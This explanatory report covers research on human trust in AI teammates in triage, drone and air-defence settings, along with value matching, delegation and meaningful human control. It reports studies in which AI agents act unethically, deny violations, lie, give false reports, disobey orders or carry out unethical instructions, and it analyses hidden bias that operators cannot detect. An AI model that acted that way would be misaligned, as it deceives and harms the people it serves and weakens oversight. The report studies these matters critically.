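In the Moment measures a medic's priorities before the mission. An agent can also try to learn a person's priorities during the work. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated search for gunmen. Each participant played a soldier who visited 40 sites in a town. At each site, a drone estimated the chance of a threat, and an agent recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Meeting a gunman without the robot reduced the soldier's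 health by 5 points. Deploying the robot took about 15 seconds, and the mission had a time limit.

The agent represents the soldier's priorities with a single weight *w* between 0 and 1:

cost = *w* × health lost + (1 − *w*) × time lost

A soldier with a high *w* will accept delays to stay safe. The agent can't see *w*, so it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the weights that best explain the soldier's choices.

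In the simulation described in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a soldier who meets a gunman unprotected loses 10 units of health, and deploying the robot takes 10 units of time. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to a soldier being cautious (*w* = 0.9) or hurried (*w* = 0.5), and the chance of a threat is 70%.

| | Expected cost of going straight in | Cost of sending the robot | Chance of sending the robot |
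|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious soldier | 0.9 × 10 × 0.7 = 6.3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 99.5% |
| Hurried soldier | 0.5 × 10 × 0.7 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 18% |

The last column assumes that soldiers who decide for themselves usually, but not always, choose the lower-cost option, and that the difference in cost affects how often they do. The model also assumes that soldiers follow the agent with a probability equal to their trust in it.

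The agent recommends going straight in. If the soldier sends the robot anyway, the agent's estimated probability that the soldier is cautious rises from 50% to 85%. If the soldier goes in as advised, the estimate falls to 36% when trust is 0.5, but only to 48% when trust is 0.9, because a soldier who trusts the agent that much would probably have followed the advice whatever their priorities.

This kind of agent therefore learns most from an operator who overrides it and very little from one who nearly always complies. If it starts with the wrong priorities, an operator who trusts it too much may never give it enough evidence to correct them.

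### When learning the weights raised trust

In their experiments with people, Bhat and colleagues compared three agents. A fixed agent assumed that the participant shared its weights. A second agent learned the participant's weights and used them to predict behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own. The adaptive agent learned the participant's weights and adopted them. Every participant completed one mission with each agent.

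In the first experiment, with 30 students, the agent started with a good estimate of what people wanted, based on earlier participants from the same university, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 other students, the agent started without any estimate. The table shows the averages.

| | Fixed agent | Learns but keeps its own weights | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
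| Good starting estimate: trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No starting estimate: trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Learning the weights raised trust considerably when the agent started without a good estimate of them, but made no significant difference when it started with one. In the first experiment, people said they would rely less on the adaptive agent than on the fixed one. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive agent's small adjustments may have made it harder to predict.

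Participants in the second experiment ended up trusting the adaptive agent slightly less than participants in the first trusted the fixed agents. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, but it suggests that one sensible default for everyone can work about as well as learning each person's values. The fixed agents in the second experiment seem to have done badly because they suited hardly anybody. Most participants were students of similar age at one university, and a default would work less well for a group whose values differed more.

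Performance did not change significantly in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues calculated performance from the health and time left at the end, weighted by each participant's stated preferences, so the score should have favoured an agent that shared those preferences. With 24 people, a real gain of five or six points could easily have gone undetected. But participants in the second experiment believed they performed better with the adaptive agent, and they found the work less frustrating.

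The paper with the simulation also reports on these 24 people and offers an explanation. Participants could see the threat level and the time costs, so they could make good decisions without the agent and acted in much the same way whatever it recommended. On this account, agreement with the adaptive agent was higher mainly because it learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

The simulation suggests that a mismatch matters mainly when danger is common. Simulated soldiers kept trusting an agent with different priorities when 30% of sites held a threat, but lost trust in it when 70% did. This follows partly from the simulation's design, which counts a recommendation as a failure when the other action would have turned out better by the soldier's own weights, and lowers trust after each failure. A mismatch that leads to many failures is therefore almost certain to reduce trust.

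In one simulated pair, the soldier lost trust in the agent even though their values matched. Both were extremely cautious and threats were rare, so the agent kept sending the robot into empty buildings. Each time, the soldier saw only that the delay had been unnecessary. An operator who judges an agent by single outcomes can lose trust in it even when it does what the operator's own values require.

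### Does a better match deserve more trust?

The experiments with medics and students show that matching can raise trust. Whether that trust is appropriate depends on how well the agent does its job, although Turek describes In the Moment's alignment score as a way of establishing "appropriate trust". People's willingness to delegate to an agent doesn't show that it does its job well, because people also delegate to unreliable agents.

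A medic who knows that an AI agent shares their priorities has good reason to expect it to choose as they would when the facts are clear. This makes the agent more predictable and lets the medic delegate without giving up priorities they will have to answer for. But shared priorities are no reason to think that the agent can recognise internal bleeding.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* similarly argues that a rational decision to delegate has to weigh an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take. An agent would need perfectly matched values only if someone trusted it with every kind of problem.

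An AI teammate that is a poorer match for its operator can be the better choice. In an invented example, 80 of 100 triage decisions depend on correctly judging who is more badly hurt, and the other 20 are true ties that depend on the medic's priorities.

| | Right about injuries (of 80) | Chooses as the medic would (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched agent | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| Unmatched agent | 76 | 10 | 86 |

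The medic would approve of more decisions by the unmatched agent. But a medic who saw only the 20 ties, the kind of decision In the Moment studies, would probably trust the matched agent more. McVay and colleagues report trust and delegation preferences, but not medical accuracy or patient outcomes, so their results don't show whether the medics' trust was any better calibrated with the matched agent.

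A pilot study for the same programme, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gives some support to the objection that matching leads to overtrust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited 263 civilians with no medical training and showed them triage decisions by an AI. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Participants had little basis for judging whether either choice was medically sound, so they were treating agreement with their own choice as a sign of quality.

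Explanations made the most difference when participants already agreed with the AI. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it. This is worrying if explanations are supposed to reveal a matched agent's mistakes, because people seem most receptive to explanations when they see no reason to object.

Agreement can be a useful guide when the operator and the agent reach their answers separately. They did so in the earlier example of 100 radar tracks, and about 90% of the answers they shared were correct. If designers had instead built the agent to copy the operator's answers, the two would have agreed on all 100 tracks but been right on only 70. The more an agent's agreement comes from matching, the weaker the evidence it gives that the operator is right.

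People may not notice this loss. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines (2022)*, participants made predictions with artificial decision aids that resembled human judgment to different degrees. They found the human-like aids more useful, but their accuracy improved slightly more with aids that were unlike people. The aids differed in their predictions, not their values, so a designer could in principle match an agent's values to its operator's while keeping its factual judgments independent.

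*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models (2026)* shows how one might separate an agent's values from its medical judgement. It splits emergency triage into the probability that a patient needs emergency care and a value judgement about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone in unnecessarily. If a medic thinks that missing an emergency is nine times as bad, it is worth sending in any patient whose probability is above 10%. Researchers can check the probabilities against what happened to patients, while the medic sets the ratio. An operator could then trust the agent's values and its medical judgement to different degrees, which a single alignment score doesn't allow.

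### Favouring one's own side

Matching an agent to someone's values can also reproduce priorities that the person shouldn't act on. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, and it forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinion and similar criteria. A medic who treats a lightly wounded friend before a dying enemy violates the convention, and an agent that copies the medic repeats the violation.

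The distance formula can't prevent this by itself. In the worked example, suppose the careless driver is bleeding to death and the rescuer has a broken arm. The ratings for affiliation and merit could stay the same, because neither attribute measures urgency. An agent with a target based on affiliation alone would still treat the rescuer.

*ALIGN (2025)* describes a demonstration of this, in which a language model had to choose which of two patients to treat first, a thief or a person who had tried to stop him. The unadjusted model treated the thief first because his injuries were more serious. After the designers told it to give great weight to moral merit, it treated the other patient first. The Geneva rule wouldn't apply to this civilian case, and the designers instructed the model in words rather than using the distance formula. But the demonstration shows that matching can override a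 medical reason that the unadjusted model had acted on.

DARPA's reply is that the programme concerns difficult choices with several defensible answers. Turek said in DARPA's announcement that the lack of a right answer "prevents us from using conventional AI evaluation techniques", which need people to agree on the correct result. *DARPA's In the Moment* also describes the programme as being about decisions on which experts disagree. Dstl's affiliation scenarios fit this description, since the patients' injuries were comparable and so urgency gave no basis for choosing between them.

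This is a good reply for real ties. Someone's priorities have to break the tie, and an experienced medic who is answerable for the result seems a better source than whatever a language model happened to pick up in training. But disagreement among experts doesn't show that all of their answers are defensible, because some experts may be ignoring the law. Even in a tie, always putting enemy soldiers last would be hard to reconcile with the ban on distinctions by nationality. Favouring one's own unit over another unit of the same army is less clear-cut.

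The reply also depends on correctly identifying ties. An agent that mistakes a serious wound for a minor one may see a tie where there isn't one, and then apply the medic's preference for their own unit. A fixed rule could limit the damage by first removing every option that passes over a more urgent patient, and applying the medic's priorities only to the options left. But the rule would still rely on the agent's assessment of the wounds, and a medic who trusts the agent because it shares their values may be less likely to check it.

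The choice of priorities matters more when decisions affect more patients. Dstl hopes that delegating to AI guided by an experienced medic's principles will let medics treat larger groups faster. A medic who slightly favours their own unit affects only the few patients they can reach, but an agent matched to that medic's values could apply the same preference to hundreds of casualties, including patients whom medics with different priorities would have treated first.

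## How do people respond when an AI teammate acts unethically?

An agent with fixed rules or matched values can still do something its operator considers wrong. An ordinary error, such as misreading a radar track, suggests that the agent is less capable than the operator thought. Unethical conduct raises doubts about the agent's morals, because it may have understood the situation perfectly and harmed someone anyway. In experiments, people noticed such conduct and trusted the agent less afterwards, and apologies did little to restore their trust. But people may still use an agent whose morals they no longer trust.

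### Forty teams and an unethical agent

In the main experiment, reported in *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024; online 2022), forty teams of two people and one autonomous teammate each completed three simulated missions. In every mission, the autonomous teammate acted ethically or unethically and then offered an apology or a denial.

Teams with an unethical agent trusted it significantly less, and they also trusted the team as a whole less. They rated the agent as much less ethical, so they had noticed the violations. Their mission scores did not differ significantly from those of the other teams, but they finished faster.

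The faster times don't show that unethical conduct makes a team more efficient. Sparing civilians often takes extra steps, such as waiting or choosing a longer route, so the unethical act may have been quicker to carry out. In that case, the time saved depended on which acts the experimenters chose. Teams may also have spent less time communicating with an agent they distrusted, which could do harm in a harder mission. The result for scores is also uncertain, because an experiment with only about twenty teams in each group could easily have missed a moderate difference.

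Trust in the human partner held steady or increased despite the loss of trust in the AI, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) ran a companion study, *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, with the same kind of team, in which someone working for the researchers played the AI. The AI's conduct was mostly unrelated to trust in the human teammate, though it affected how much fear, paranoia and scepticism participants felt towards that person. Trust in either teammate was not significantly related to individual performance.

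An AI's misconduct may affect opinions of other AIs more than a person's misconduct affects opinions of other people. In the first study in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), immoral behaviour by a chatbot assistant lowered participants' moral opinion of chatbot assistants, and immoral behaviour by a human assistant had the same effect for human assistants. In a second study, the assistant had more individual character, and participants judged all AIs or all humans. The AI's behaviour still lowered their moral opinion of AIs in general, but the person's behaviour did not affect their opinion of humanity.

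In the fighter-pilot simulation described earlier, one drone's error did not significantly lower trust in the other three. The two results are compatible, since one concerns moral judgements and the other concerns trust after a mild technical fault. Together they suggest that a crew might hold one drone's unethical act against the other drones, but not its technical error. No experiment has yet directly compared the two kinds of failure in the same team.

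### Why apologies and denials failed

Neither the apology nor the denial restored trust among the forty teams. Apologies help a little on average after ordinary errors, but they may work less well after unethical conduct, because an agent that apologises for deliberately harming someone confirms that it wasn't trying to help, whereas apologising for a faulty sensor implies that it was. A denial avoids this admission, but people who saw the act have little reason to believe it.

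The design also made trust repair unlikely. An unethical agent misbehaved in all three missions, so participants who accepted its first apology soon saw it do wrong again. Participants were right to stay wary, and a successful apology would have made their trust less accurate. Since the agent always gave an apology or a denial, the experiment can't show whether either was better than silence. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, only about ten teams heard each message from an unethical agent, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

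In the companion study, trust in the AI returned to its first-mission level by the third mission, which seems to contradict this result. But Schelble and colleagues measured trust after each mission, so an unethical AI had already committed its first violation before the first measurement. Trust may have fallen further in the second mission and then recovered only to a level that was already low. The recovery may also mean that participants got used to the agent's behaviour, which would be worrying.

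Denying a violation can make matters worse when the violation seems to show a lack of integrity. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), a robot broke the trust of 82 participants, framed the violation as a failure of either competence or integrity, and then apologised or denied it. People were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot when it had framed the violation as one of integrity and then denied it. Retaliation by an operator, such as withholding information, creates a further problem on top of the original violation.

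Explanations have mixed effects. Kox and colleagues found that explaining a deliberate choice restored trust in the agent's ability but not in its other qualities. In an online experiment by Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), explanations increased trust when an AI teammate had disobeyed orders but reduced it when the AI had lied. This may be how explanations should work, since saving a civilian can be a good reason to disobey an order, while explaining a lie mainly shows that the agent is willing to lie.

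### What pilots would want

In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 U.S. Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and an unethical act might not reduce their trust in it. The same act probably would reduce their trust once they considered the machine mature.

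The pilots would want to understand how the machine had reached its decision before trusting it again, although they doubted that they could. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. The experiment with forty teams didn't test what the pilots asked for, because the agents that offered apologies or denials kept misbehaving. A better test would have the agent explain itself and then behave differently in the next mission. Some teams should also work with an agent that promises to improve and doesn't, because an agent can easily claim that it is improving whether or not it is.

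The parental attitude is clearly useful in training, where an instructor expects mistakes and corrects them. It is riskier in combat, where an agent's immaturity does not lessen the harm to a civilian it kills. It could also lead people to trust an agent they should distrust. That may have happened in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, where teams who knew that their AI pilot was still in development trusted it more, even after its false reports. Maturity is also hard to judge in software, since an update can change the behaviour of an agent that a human pilot has known for years.

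These pilots were experienced operators, but they were talking about machines most had probably never worked with. Participants in the experiments did work with an agent, but they were mostly students, cadets and online volunteers. It would be useful to know whether pilots are as forgiving in a simulator as they expect to be.

### Trusting an agent's ability but not its morals

Moral trust is the belief that an agent is honest and well-intentioned, while competence trust is the belief that it can do the job. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found signs that people separate the two. They held focus groups with participants who had just worked with a simulated agent that committed ethical violations and then apologised for them or denied them. Participants thought less of the agent and trusted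 it less, and neither the apology nor the denial helped. But they still felt they could trust it to perform tasks.

In another part of the research, people read scenarios in which an agent recommended actions that followed or violated ethical principles. The type of violation affected how unethical they considered the agent, but not how much they trusted it. People may therefore consider how serious a violation is when judging an agent's ethics, but base their trust mostly on whether a violation occurred.

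In *Capable but Amoral*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) measured the two kinds of trust separately. They asked 428 people to play drone operators with 30 seconds to make each decision. Some participants delivered gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others chose where to shoot down a terrorist drone before it reached a football stadium. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI.

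In one gas-mask decision, the drone could go to a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed but saves about 28 people on average, while the others each save about 44. Reasonable people can disagree about which to choose. Both experts favoured the option most likely to succeed in half of their decisions and the one with the best average result in the other half, and neither gave clearly bad advice.

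| Average rating | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Moral responsibility for harm (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |

Participants thought the AI was more capable and the human more moral, even though both gave equally good advice. Many also doubted that moral words applied to a machine. An average of about 121 people said each moral item in the questionnaire, such as whether the expert was sincere, did not fit the AI, compared with about 45 for the human.

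This probably explains part of the AI's lead in overall trust. A simple average of the two kinds of trust is almost the same for the human (5.08) and the AI (5.06). But the overall score excludes items that people consider inapplicable, and for the AI these were mostly the moral ones, so its score depends more on ability, where it did best. A buyer who saw only overall trust could conclude that people trusted the AI more, without knowing that many of them had declined to judge its morals.

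Lower moral trust did not make people rely on the AI less. At first, they rejected the expert's choice about half the time, whether the expert was a human or an AI. By the fourth decision, they rejected 43% of the human's choices and 38% of the AI's. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that people rejected the AI's choices significantly less often than the human's in the last two decisions. These test results are hard to reconcile with the percentages, though, because a six-point gap in the second decision was not significant and a five-point gap in the fourth was highly significant. The safer conclusion is that people relied on the two about equally.

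This experiment shows that people will rely on a machine whose morals they rate lower than a person's. It doesn't show how they respond after the machine behaves badly, because the AI never gave clearly bad advice. For the same reason, it couldn't compare responses to ethical and unethical advice, although *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes it as showing that people accepted the AI's advice more readily when it followed ethical principles.

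Some cadets in Tossell and colleagues' robot-adviser study, described earlier, made the same distinction. One said the robot was "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the cadets with a human adviser questioned that person's basic capacity for moral reasoning. Yet the robot's moral advice changed about the same share of decisions as the human's.

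Surveys of the general public also find distrust. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies in which 2,604 people were more averse to moral advice from an AI than from a human. Even when they agreed with the AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. The cadets' behaviour suggests that such expectations poorly predict how much an AI will influence people once they work with it.

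Splitting trust in this way can be sensible. An operator might let an agent with bad judgement about civilian harm plan fuel stops but not choose targets. Lee and See call this specificity. Splitting trust works less well if the agent has lied, because an agent that conceals civilian casualties is also unreliable as a source of information. Some technical tasks also contain moral choices. Planning an ambulance route involves one when two patients need the same ambulance, and the operator has to notice this in time to take the decision back from the agent.

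### Do people notice misconduct that helps the mission?

The forty teams noticed the violations even though their agents' conduct did not measurably harm their scores and may have saved them time. A commander who compared only scores and times would have preferred the unethical agents, and would have learned what was wrong with them only by asking their human teammates.

But these agents followed a script, and researchers studying reactions to misconduct have to choose acts that participants will recognise. Real misconduct can be much harder to see. Suppose a triage agent should break ties evenly between a medic's own unit and another, but favours the medic's unit 65% of the time. Over 20 ties, it will choose the medic's unit 13 times on average. A fair agent would do so at least 13 times in about 13% of such runs, so even a medic who kept count would have little basis for an accusation.

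An operator may also see the harm without knowing whether it was a failure of competence or of ethics. A drone that fires near civilians may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them and fired anyway, and both look the same from the control room. Participants in an experiment don't face this ambiguity when the agent is scripted to commit an unmistakable violation.

The cadets' moral dilemma shows how a benefit can make a troubling recommendation more acceptable. Its five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million. The adviser's first recommendation, to minimise total deaths, therefore meant sacrificing every civilian.

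Many of the cadets who changed their choice after this advice moved only part of the way toward it. The median choice moved from sacrificing most of the soldiers to sacrificing soldiers and civilians in equal measure. One cadet chose the "next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Others refused to change their choice because soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. The cadets saw the moral problem, and many of them compromised on it to lower the death toll. Whether they were wrong to compromise depends on one's view of ethics, and a strict utilitarian would say they hadn't gone far enough.

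### How an AI affects the operator's own conduct

An AI can also affect what its operator does. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Belgian researchers asked cadets playing drone operators to decide whether to attack. They worked without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations. An aggressive system could therefore lead to more harm even if a person makes every final decision.

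The cadets felt less responsible when they worked with an AI than when they worked without one. But their implicit sense of agency was stronger in morally difficult situations than in easy ones. This is the feeling of causing an outcome, which researchers infer without asking about it directly. Together, the results suggest that a person can feel closely involved in a moral decision and still say that the responsibility is partly someone else's.

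In the later experiment by Salatino and colleagues, the small drop in felt responsibility under time pressure depended on the type of decision. It appeared in moral dilemmas, where the average rating fell from 73.8 with 15 seconds to decide to 70.3 with 4 seconds. The experiment may have found no effect of the AI on attacks because the AI's advice did not consistently favour attack or restraint, so shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

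Tolmeijer and colleagues found that participants felt as responsible when advised by an AI as when advised by a human expert. This may not contradict the previous finding, because the study had no condition in which people decided alone, and any adviser, human or machine, may reduce the operator's sense of responsibility. Participants had also heard during training that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome, which may have kept their ratings high.

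Participants held the AI much less responsible than the human expert, and they assigned some responsibility to its programmer (3.69 out of 7) and its seller (3.81). It made little difference whether the operator had to approve the expert's choice or could only veto it. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a person with little real control could become a scapegoat for the AI's decisions. They recommend that when time is short, an AI should state which value guided its advice, such as saving the largest expected number of people. An operator could read that in a second or two and would at least know what they were agreeing to.

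Reduced responsibility may also tempt people to use an agent for things they would hesitate to do themselves. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in dividing money with another person gave that person significantly less. People with a stronger concern for others were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference was not simply due to selfish people choosing it. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it.

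*AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, who behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. The AI systems also carried out unethical instructions more often than humans did. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, about half of the participants stayed honest when the AI learned from examples, but only 12% to 16% did when they could give it a goal.

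Cheating is very different from deciding to fire a missile, and soldiers face discipline that online participants don't. Still, delegation in fast operations often means setting a goal in advance and letting the agent work out the details. An operator who tells an agent to stop every incoming drone may avoid thinking about which neighbourhoods the debris will hit. A system that makes the operator accept each rule by name, as Arkin's governor did, leaves less room for such vague instructions.

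## Who decides when there is no time to deliberate?

Operators often give an agent a goal in advance because they expect to have no time to decide later. In missile defence they are right, because the missile's speed limits how long they have. But in planned targeting, commanders themselves determine how much time there is for each decision when they choose how many targets to attack and how many people will check them.

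### Two kinds of haste

If a military wants to attack 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the American pace on the first day of the war with Iran, spending 30 minutes checking each one would take 500 hours of work. That would require about 21 reviewers working around the clock, or 63 working eight-hour shifts. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, one person could check all 1,000 in under six hours.

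Sixty-three reviewers is not many for a campaign of that size. The work can also start early because buildings don't move, and two people working eight-hour days could check the whole list in about a month. The wall between the school in Minab and the naval base had stood for roughly ten years, so a reviewer could have found it weeks before the strike.

The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, which implies that it had up to about 200 before. If checking a target takes 30 minutes, which is my assumption for this example, 200 people could have checked 1,000 targets by working two and a half hours each, while 20 would have needed 25 hours each, longer than the day they had. These staff also had other duties, but a shortage like this comes from a staffing decision, not from the speed of a weapon.

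Commanders can have good reasons to hurry anyway. Striking everything on the first day preserves surprise, and a mobile missile launcher left until the second day may have fired by then. But these reasons are much stronger for launchers than for buildings, so they don't justify rushing the whole target list.

Some time pressure is only partly unavoidable. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. The partner's analysts, whom the commander has never met, had spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. If the target is about to drive away, the 90-second limit may be unavoidable. But the organisation could have brought in the commander and legal officer several hours earlier, so part of the time pressure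 comes from its decision to involve them late.

### Four ways to divide authority

The difference between approval and veto grows when many decisions arrive at once. Suppose an air-defence agent reports 20 incoming missiles within a minute, but two of them are friendly aircraft. The operator always identifies a track correctly but needs ten seconds to check each one, and so has time to check only six, picked at random.

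If the operator must approve each shot, the battery fires only at missiles among the six tracks the operator has time to check. If the operator can only veto shots, it fires at every track except the friendly aircraft among those six. Under advance delegation, a commander has told the agent to fire at any missile outside a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. Under hand-over of hard cases, the agent deals with the 16 clearest tracks itself and passes the four most doubtful to the operator, who has time to check all four.

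| Arrangement | Missiles not engaged (of 18) | Friendly aircraft fired on (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | 12.6 on average | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 1.4 on average |
| Advance delegation, both aircraft in the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Advance delegation, one aircraft outside it | 0 | 1 |
| Hand-over, both aircraft among the doubtful tracks | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-over, one aircraft not flagged | 0 | 1 |

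Delegation and hand-over can do much better than approval or veto here, but delegation requires someone to set the right limits in advance, and hand-over requires the agent to recognise which tracks are doubtful. The Patriot software that mistook a British Tornado for a missile shows how both could fail. Its criteria for recognising missiles were too broad, so the limits set in advance were wrong. An agent confident in the same mistake would not have handed the case over.

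Delegating a decision in advance gives a commander time to discuss the limits with lawyers and test them in exercises, which is impossible in the last ten seconds. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within a narrow range of conditions that people set beforehand. However, a bad limit affects every engagement until someone changes it.

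An agent can also hand over only the morally difficult cases. In a hospital, it might place most patients itself but call a doctor when two patients need the last intensive-care bed. This requires less of the agent, which must recognise a moral choice but need not resolve it. But it can still fail to recognise one. An agent that had only the outdated record of the school in Minab would have classified the building as military and found no dilemma to hand over.

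Any hand-over also needs a default in case the operator doesn't answer in time. The agent can act alone, which gives the operator a veto over the hard cases, or wait, which requires the operator to approve them. The designer still has to choose between these defaults for the cases where the choice matters most.

### A triage experiment with three team designs

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, let seven Dutch health professionals try different divisions of authority in a simulated pandemic. Four had volunteered in triage and three worked in hospitals. In each round, they assigned 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while waiting for a decision.

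In the first round, participants worked alone. In the second, an agent gave advice and they made every decision. In the third, an agent divided the patients between itself and the participant, who could change the division. In the last, the agent decided everything and the participant could only watch and ask for explanations.

In the last two rounds, the agents followed priorities that each participant had set in a questionnaire. Severe symptoms scored 3 points, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1, and a patient needed 2.5 for intensive care. Participants could favour patients by age, profession, gender or whether they had children, and each preference added or subtracted a quarter of a point. A patient with average symptoms who was favoured on two of these traits qualified for intensive care.

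Participants felt most in control when the agent only gave advice, and all seven felt responsible for their patients. Yet many changed their decision when the advice differed from their own view. They took the advice to represent what doctors generally do, and one said, "all those other doctors probably know best." But it came from ten people with no medical expertise, who had assigned the same patients without any limit on beds.

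When the agent shared the work, participants found it faster and valued being able to take patients back. But most struggled to keep an overview. Both sides drew on the same intensive-care beds and the agent might fill the last one, so participants felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Dividing the patients removed some decisions but added monitoring. The same would happen to two air-defence operators who shared a stock of interceptors with an agent.

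All participants were uncomfortable when the agent decided alone. They did not feel responsible for its decisions, and none felt that the questionnaire had given them control, although some agreed that the agent had followed their answers. This is a problem for advance delegation, because people who set the limits themselves may still feel like bystanders once the agent starts to act, and so have little motivation to supervise it.

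The agents could explain how confident they were, which facts had mattered, or why they had preferred one option to another. Participants seldom read these explanations. One participant who was watching the agent said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Afterwards, participants called the explanations useful, and several suggested pictures instead of text. They mostly asked for an explanation when they disagreed with the agent. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means people will rarely check the agent's reasons when they have made the same mistake as the agent.

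With seven participants, the study can suggest problems but can't show how common they are. Everyone tried the designs in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences, and one person missed the round with shared work. The paper also gives conflicting counts of how many participants preferred the advice-only design, ranging from three to all seven. Most importantly, van der Waa and colleagues report how much control people felt they had, but not how many patients survived. Survival matters here because patients could die waiting for a decision, and the design people disliked most made decisions fastest.

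### What meaningful human control requires

These designs are meant to achieve meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons that has no agreed definition. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group, which held that people must be able to make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. They also cite the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions. The system must respond to people's moral reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who properly understood what was morally at stake.

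In practice, this asks for three things from the operator's position:

- Knowledge. The operator has to understand the situation and the agent well enough to predict what it will do. The Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic, and the triage participants didn't know where the advice came from.
- Time. The operator needs long enough to use that knowledge. Part of this time can come months earlier, when people design the agent or set its limits, so meaningful control does not always require approval of each action.
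- Power to refuse. A refusal has to change what happens, and the operator has to be able to afford it. An officer who expects punishment for every missed target, but none for a mistaken strike, has little real power to say no.

An arrangement can meet two of these conditions and still fail. A reviewer with 20 seconds to decide may have full authority to reject a target and access to all the relevant photographs, but no time to open them.

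Van der Waa and colleagues propose to measure meaningful control by whether people feel in control, whether the team follows written rules, and whether its conduct matches people's moral values. These measures are useful, but an agent that happened to behave well while its operator wrongly felt in charge would do well on all three. A direct test would have operators refuse some recommendations or change their instructions during an exercise, to see whether the outcome changed.

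The Cove suggests procedures that would better inform the people who authorise strikes. The operator would read out the AI's recommendation, its confidence, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander would repeat each item before authorising a strike. Strikes above a set level of risk would need a second person's approval. The legal officer would ask five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

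However, the procedures don't provide enough time to deliberate. Thirty seconds for five questions leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. Nobody can judge in six seconds whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so the script can work only if the lawyer has settled most of the answers beforehand. The script would then be a final check that nothing has changed, which is realistic in 30 seconds.

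### What governments and institutions require

Most official policies call for people to keep some control over force, but few specify how much. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove compares this with other governments' wording.

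| Who | Standard |
|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| United Kingdom | "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| 42 states in a joint statement of September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

The word "appropriate" is useful because a missile crew and a planning staff can't use the same procedure, but it also lets a military call a 20-second review appropriate. A fixed minimum review time would be easier to enforce, although a reviewer could meet it just by waiting. A rule requiring someone to compare recent and older satellite photographs before each planned strike would be harder to meet without reviewing the target.

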